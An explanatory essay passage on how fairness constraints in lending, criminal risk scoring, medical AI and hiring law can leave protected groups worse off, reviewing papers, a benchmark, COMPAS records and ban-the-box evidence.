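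The same amendments removed much of the federal pressure for equal results. Regulation B had long allowed disparate-impact claims, which challenge neutral policies that hurt one group more without a good business reason. The CFPB now holds that ECOA does not authorize such claims. It worried, among other things, that lenders would consider protected characteristics to avoid liability, as the bank in the model does. Mortgage lenders similarly argue that a New Jersey disparate-impact rule pushes them towards race-conscious choices (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

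The federal changes had an effective date of July 21, 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's bulletin *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). At least two lawsuits challenge them. Fair housing and fair lending organizations filed one in Washington in May, according to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed another in October, according to Rouzer's announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

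Requiring equal loan rates can eliminate the benefit of Theorem 4 entirely if the bank ignores group membership. Suppose everyone with a certain feature repays and everyone without it defaults, and 40 of 100 people in group 0 have the feature, compared with 60 of 100 in group 1. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 2. A bank that may use group membership satisfies DP by cutting group 1 to 40 loans, and group 0 keeps its 40. A bank that may not use it can equalize the groups' loan rates only by lending at the same rate to people with and without the feature. Lending to all 200 people would lose the bank 100, so it lends to nobody.

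Group 0 loses all its loans here even though the regulator has the utilities exactly right and no loan hurts anyone. The example is extreme, since disparate-impact law never required exactly equal rates, but it shows that the theorem depends on the bank being free to set each group's approvals separately. Hu and Chen (2020) likewise found that, for a standard machine-learning classifier, tightening a cap on the welfare gap between groups can leave both groups worse off.

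### Firms that choose how well to predict

Theorem 4 also takes the bank's information as given and leaves out rival lenders. In practice, a firm decides how much to spend on telling good applicants from bad ones, and a constraint can change that decision. Hardt and colleagues hoped that EO would make banks invest more in prediction. But Luan, Singh and Dai (2026), in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, report that in Fu and colleagues' (2022) model, requiring equal impact can lead a firm to underinvest in learning and can leave everyone worse off, including the protected group.

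Luan and colleagues study an AI firm that chooses how accurate its diagnostic tool will be for each of two groups of patients, and a physician who then decides, patient by patient, whether to consult it. Improving accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. If the tool is less accurate for that group, and following it leads to the wrong treatment for one of the group's patients, the physician faces a legal penalty. They based this penalty on a 2024 federal rule against discrimination through clinical algorithms.

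A simplified calculation shows how the penalty can backfire. Suppose the right treatment is worth 1, the tool is right 80 percent of the time for disadvantaged patients, and using it does not reduce the physician's payoff. Without a penalty, she consults it whenever she is less than 80 percent sure of the treatment. A penalty of 0.5 for each error lowers her payoff by 0.1 on average when she follows the tool, so she now consults it only when she is less than 70 percent sure. The model assumes that her initial probability that one of two treatments is right is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Her use of the tool therefore drops from 60 to 40 percent of disadvantaged patients, while her use of it for the advantaged group does not change.

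In the full model, larger penalties can reverse the effect. The firm invests more in accuracy for the disadvantaged group, or switches to a tool that is equally accurate for both groups, and the physician's use of the tool rises again. A weak penalty can therefore be worse for disadvantaged patients than either a strong one or none.

The alternative of requiring equal accuracy outright is risky. Luan and colleagues find that the firm often complies by making the tool much less accurate for the advantaged group and only slightly more accurate for the other. Physicians who earn a fee for using AI may then also use it where it is inappropriate. As a result, both groups can end up worse off, even if they differ only in the cost of improving the tool's accuracy.

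## Evidence from loan data, benchmarks and real policies

Ben-Porat and colleagues proved their results for any population of borrowers and illustrated them with invented populations. They ran no experiments, so how often fairness constraints do harm in practice is an open question. Other researchers have looked for harm in census, court and loan records, and economists have studied laws that restrict what employers may ask. None of them measured what a decision was worth to the people it affected, so their evidence bears on mismatch only indirectly, and much of it concerns other ways a constraint can go wrong.

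### Narrower gaps that help nobody

In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2019) studied what happens as a fairness constraint gets stricter. They compared women with men in the Adult dataset, a set of US census records that researchers use to test methods for predicting who has a high income. A positive prediction represents a loan or some other benefit, and a group's welfare is the share of its members who receive a positive prediction. The classifier is a support vector machine, which draws a straight boundary through the data and gives everyone on one side a positive prediction.

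The constraint caps the covariance between a person's sex and their distance from the decision boundary. On this dataset, a cap above about 0.175 has no effect. As Hu and Chen tightened the cap below that level, both groups' welfare rose and fell instead of improving steadily. At some settings, a stricter cap left both groups worse off and increased the classifier's error.

This can happen because the cap applies to distances from the boundary, while people care about which side they are on. The classifier can meet a slightly stricter cap by moving people nearer to the boundary without anyone crossing it. Hu and Chen prove that wherever the constraint has any effect, it can be tightened slightly without changing anyone's prediction. This is not very surprising, since predictions change one person at a time. Their more worrying result gives conditions under which the next person to cross the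 boundary loses a positive prediction and nobody gains one.

Everyone here wants a positive prediction, so people agree about what they value. The problem comes from using distance as a substitute for the predictions themselves, which Hu and Chen do because limits on predictions are much harder to optimize. Theorem 4's guarantee does not apply here because the classifier has to use a single straight boundary.

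A developer can instead require that no group end up worse off than it was under an ordinary model. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, built a benchmark called NH-Fair around that requirement. They tried 13 methods, most of them designed to reduce bias, on seven sets of images, including faces, skin lesions and birds. For each method they picked the version that did best by the no-harm standard on validation data, and then compared it on new data with a carefully tuned ordinary model. Adding up their results gives these totals:

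| Change from the ordinary model | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Both groups gain accuracy | 29 |
| Only the worse-off group gains | 9 |
| Only the better-off group gains | 13 |
| Both groups lose accuracy | 39 |

The most common result was that both groups did worse, even though the researchers had chosen the versions that seemed least likely to cause this. One method, GapReg, penalizes the model directly for any gap between the groups. It lowered accuracy for both groups on five of the seven datasets and raised it for both on none. On the task of recognizing wavy hair in photographs of celebrities, GapReg narrowed the gap between men and women from 6.8 to 5.9 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 83.8 to 83.2 percent in the worse-off group and from about 90.5 to 89.1 percent in the other.

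The best method for both groups was RandAugment, which randomly alters the training pictures and was not designed to reduce bias. Both groups did at least as well with it on every dataset, but the gap between them widened on five of the seven because the better-off group usually gained more. A regulator who looked only at the gap would prefer GapReg to RandAugment on five datasets, and that choice would usually mean lower accuracy for both groups.

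Tan and colleagues measured accuracy (or, for the medical images, a related score) rather than welfare. An accurate diagnosis clearly benefits a patient, but a correct guess about someone's hair does little for them. The experiments also include no bank with interests of its own. The benchmark provides evidence of levelling down but does not test for mismatch.

### Measures that put the wrong group ahead

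Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022), in *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied something closer to a harmful mismatch. They looked at two constraints that compare the people who receive the same decision. In lending, PPV parity requires borrowers in both groups to repay at the same rate. FOR parity requires the same of rejected applicants: equal shares of them would have repaid. (The abbreviations stand for positive predictive value and false omission rate.)

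Both constraints use averages over the people who get a particular decision, and the bank can change who those people are. The constraints are therefore not welfare-equalizing. Theorem 4 does not apply, and the worse-off group can lose loans even if every loan is worth the same to everyone.

One of their simulated populations shows this. It has two groups of equal size, with an average repayment chance of about 0.4 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1. The bank gains 7 on a repaid loan and loses 3 on a default, so without a constraint it lends to anyone whose chance is above 0.30. Under the distributions that Baumann and colleagues used, this works out to loans for about 65 percent of group 0 and 92 percent of group 1.

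Borrowers in group 0 then repay 51 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for those in group 1. By the regulator's measure, this lower rate means the bank has been too generous to group 0. To equalize the rates, as PPV parity requires, the bank raises the threshold for group 0 to 0.44 and lowers the one for group 1 to 0.08. As a result, only about 41 percent of group 0 get loans, while almost everyone in group 1 does.

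If group 1 is only a tenth the size of group 0, the bank lends to everyone in group 1 whose chance of repaying is below 0.84 and refuses everyone above that. Changing its decisions in the large group is expensive, so it mostly adjusts the small one, where it has to lower the repayment rate. Group 0 still gets fewer loans than it did without the constraint.

Baumann and colleagues then applied both constraints to records from COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending for American judges. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that PPV and FOR parity were the right tests and that COMPAS passed them. Baumann and colleagues trained their own model on ProPublica's data and worked out which defendants a judge would detain under each constraint, depending on how much the judge minded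 each kind of mistake. In these records 49 percent of non-Caucasian defendants and 40 percent of Caucasian defendants reoffended.

The table shows the risk of reoffending above which the judge detains a defendant, so a lower threshold means more people in jail. Each pair lists the threshold for Caucasian defendants first.

| The judge's view of mistakes | No constraint | PPV parity | FOR parity |
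|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds equally bad | 0.50 | 0.52 / 0.49 | 0.57 / 0.47 |
| Needless detention ten times worse | 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.85 | 0.98 / 0.62 |
| Wrongful release ten times worse | 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.15 |

In four of the six cases the threshold for non-Caucasian defendants falls, and in the other two it hardly moves. (Baumann and colleagues mention one exception in which it rises slightly. They attribute it to FOR parity in the second row, but their figures fit PPV parity.)

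The biggest change comes from FOR parity in the second row, with the judge who most wants to avoid needless detention. Without a constraint, 46 percent of the non-Caucasian defendants this judge releases reoffend, compared with 38 percent of the Caucasian ones. To equalize these rates, the judge releases nearly every Caucasian defendant and detains many more non-Caucasian defendants. The published rates imply that the share of non-Caucasian defendants detained rises from less than a tenth to about a quarter. Among those detained, the share who would not have reoffended rises from 8 to 24 percent.

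The first row shows how the measures rank the two groups in the wrong order. With no constraint, the judge detains roughly 44 percent of non-Caucasian defendants and 29 percent of Caucasian ones, so the non-Caucasian group is worse off if freedom counts as the benefit. But non-Caucasian defendants are slightly riskier on average, both among those detained and among those released, so under both constraints the judge counts as having been lenient towards them. The regulator made the same error in the main Equal Opportunity example.

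The calculation assumes a judge who follows a formula exactly, and it leaves out the interests of future victims. But it shows that the reversal can occur with real records and with measures that a company used to defend its product.

### Several lenders at once

Borrowers can usually apply to more than one bank. In *Fairness under Competition*, Gradwohl, Shapira and Tennenholtz (2025) extend the welfare-equalizing framework to this case. (Tennenholtz also co-wrote the 2021 paper.) They assume that a good borrower needs only one offer, and they ask whether good borrowers in both groups are equally likely to get at least one.

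Two lenders can each satisfy EO and still fail this test. Suppose each lender refuses 20 percent of the good borrowers in both groups. For group 1, the lenders use separate models whose mistakes are unrelated, so both lenders refuse only 4 percent of good borrowers, and the other 96 percent can get a loan. For group 0, both lenders buy the same score from an outside company, so they refuse the same 20 percent, and only 80 percent can get a loan.

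In general, if both lenders wrongly refuse a share β of good borrowers, the gap is

β(1 − β) · |ρ₀ − ρ₁|

where ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the correlations between the two lenders' decisions on good borrowers in each group. Here β is 0.2 and the correlations are 1 and 0, which gives 0.16.

The gap would vanish if a second offer were worth as much to a borrower as the first, because only the total number of offers would then matter. A regulator who checks each lender separately in effect assumes this. One can therefore see the problem as a mismatch between the assumed and actual value of extra offers, which would arise even if the regulator knew exactly what a single loan was worth.

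Making each lender fairer can also hurt a group directly. Suppose one lender serves everybody and makes mistakes only about group 1, while a second lender serves only group 1 and makes no mistakes. Every good borrower can then get a loan. If the first lender satisfies EO by also refusing some good borrowers in group 0, those borrowers cannot get a loan from either lender.

Gradwohl and colleagues tested how often fairness adjustments widen the overall gap, using about 890,000 loans that the online lender Lending Club made between 2007 and 2015. They trained two simple models to predict which borrowers would repay in full, adjusted each towards EO with standard software, and compared the overall gap before and after. They did this 500 times for each training set size. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the percentage of runs in which the gap widened.

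| The two lenders | 300 training loans | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different kinds of model, same data | 75–82 | 49–58 | 26–34 |
| Same kind of model, different data | 76–83 | 35–44 | 13–19 |
| Different models and data | 74–81 | 36–44 | 14–21 |
| One lender serves only mortgage holders | 52–60 | 5–10 | 0 |

At the largest sample size, the gap widened in 30.0, 15.6 and 17.4 percent of runs in the first three set-ups. So with plenty of data the adjustment usually did not widen the gap, and a big bank has far more than 300 loans to learn from. Tiny and large increases also count equally in these percentages. In the one run that Gradwohl and colleagues describe in detail, the gap grew from 0.02 to 0.44 percentage points, which few borrowers would notice.

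Lending Club's public data does not include race or sex, so the experiment compares people with a mortgage to people without one, and neither group is legally protected. It also measures gaps between the groups rather than their welfare, and a gap can widen while both groups get more loans, as the results for RandAugment show. The experiment is good evidence that fairness at each lender does not guarantee fairness across the market, but it does not show that anyone was harmed.

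### Laws that hide information

Ben-Porat and colleagues point to "ban the box" laws as a real-world example of harm. These laws remove the checkbox about criminal records from job applications and make employers wait until later in the process to ask. They are meant to help people with records find work and to reduce racial gaps in employment.

When job applications have no box asking about criminal records, an employer who wants to avoid people with records may guess from an applicant's group, which economists call statistical discrimination. Suppose that 60 percent of applicants in group 0 and 80 percent in group 1 have no record, and that the employer will interview only people who are at least 70 percent likely to have none. With the box, the employer interviews 60 of every 100 applicants in group 0 and 80 of every 100 in group 1. Without it, the employer interviews nobody from group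 0 and everybody from group 1.

Unawareness hides the sensitive attribute from the bank, whereas ban-the-box laws hide criminal history from employers, who then rely on the sensitive attribute instead. Here too, the harm does not depend on misjudging what people value.

Doleac and Hansen looked for this effect in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020). They used the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households, to compare places that adopted the laws at different times with places that did not. They estimated that the laws lowered employment among young black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points, or about 5 percent.

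Agan and Starr had already run a field experiment, reported in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). They sent about 15,000 fictitious applications, with names that suggested a black or a white applicant, to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. Among employers whose application forms had asked about criminal records, white applicants got 7 percent more callbacks than similar black applicants before the change and 43 percent more after it.

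The employment result has since become less certain. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, Burton and Wasser found that Doleac and Hansen's data miscoded some of the laws. After they corrected the errors, estimates from the Current Population Survey were much the same as before. But the American Community Survey no longer showed a statistically significant effect, and the difference between the two surveys' estimates was also statistically significant.

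The American Community Survey shows no effect, and a lack of data is unlikely to be the reason. Burton and Wasser point out that it has a much larger sample than the other survey and is better able to detect an effect of the size in question. They found no sign that the survey weights or the mix of people explained the disagreement between the surveys, and only limited evidence that their timing did.

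The field experiment does not have this problem, because the researchers controlled what employers saw, but it measured callbacks rather than jobs. Some applicants who got callbacks before the laws might have been hired anyway, and some who lost them might have found work with another employer. So it is quite possible that the laws led employers to discriminate more at the first stage without much effect on total employment. Ben-Porat and colleagues' claim in their preprint that the policy had reduced the job chances of black and poor applicants now looks too confident.

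The published paper also cites a 2017 Guardian article by Collinson, "How an EU gender equality ruling widened inequality". The EU's highest court ruled in 2011 that, from December 2012, insurers could no longer charge men and women different prices because of their sex. This is close to Unawareness. Insurers can still use other features that differ between men and women, such as the kind of car they drive, so average premiums can still differ. But a wider gap after the ruling is weak evidence that the ruling caused it, since the cost of claims and the mix of drivers also change over time. The case adds little to the evidence from ban-the-box laws, where researchers at least had a comparison group.

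### Field experiments and periodic checks

In a December 2021 explainer for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, Ben-Porat argued from the example of ban-the-box that improving the lives of disadvantaged people is "not a computational problem", so nobody should expect a computational solution. He called for large field experiments, for computer scientists to work with economists, and for periodic checks on how the people affected are doing.

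A lender could learn something about what loans are worth by approving a random selection of applicants just below its threshold and tracking their finances. This would show whether the extra loans that a constraint produces benefit borrowers, as the proof of Theorem 4 assumes, but the experiment wouldn't identify which group is disadvantaged, because that depends on what loans are worth to people who already qualify. To measure that the same way, the lender would have to refuse some of its safest customers at random, which few lenders or regulators would accept. They would probably have to rely on surveys or on natural experiments such as a branch closing.

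Periodic checks are easier to arrange, but the checks on ban-the-box laws took years and did not settle whether employment fell. The laws were public, and two large government surveys covered the people affected. Researchers still recorded some of the laws incorrectly, and with those errors corrected, the two surveys give conflicting results.
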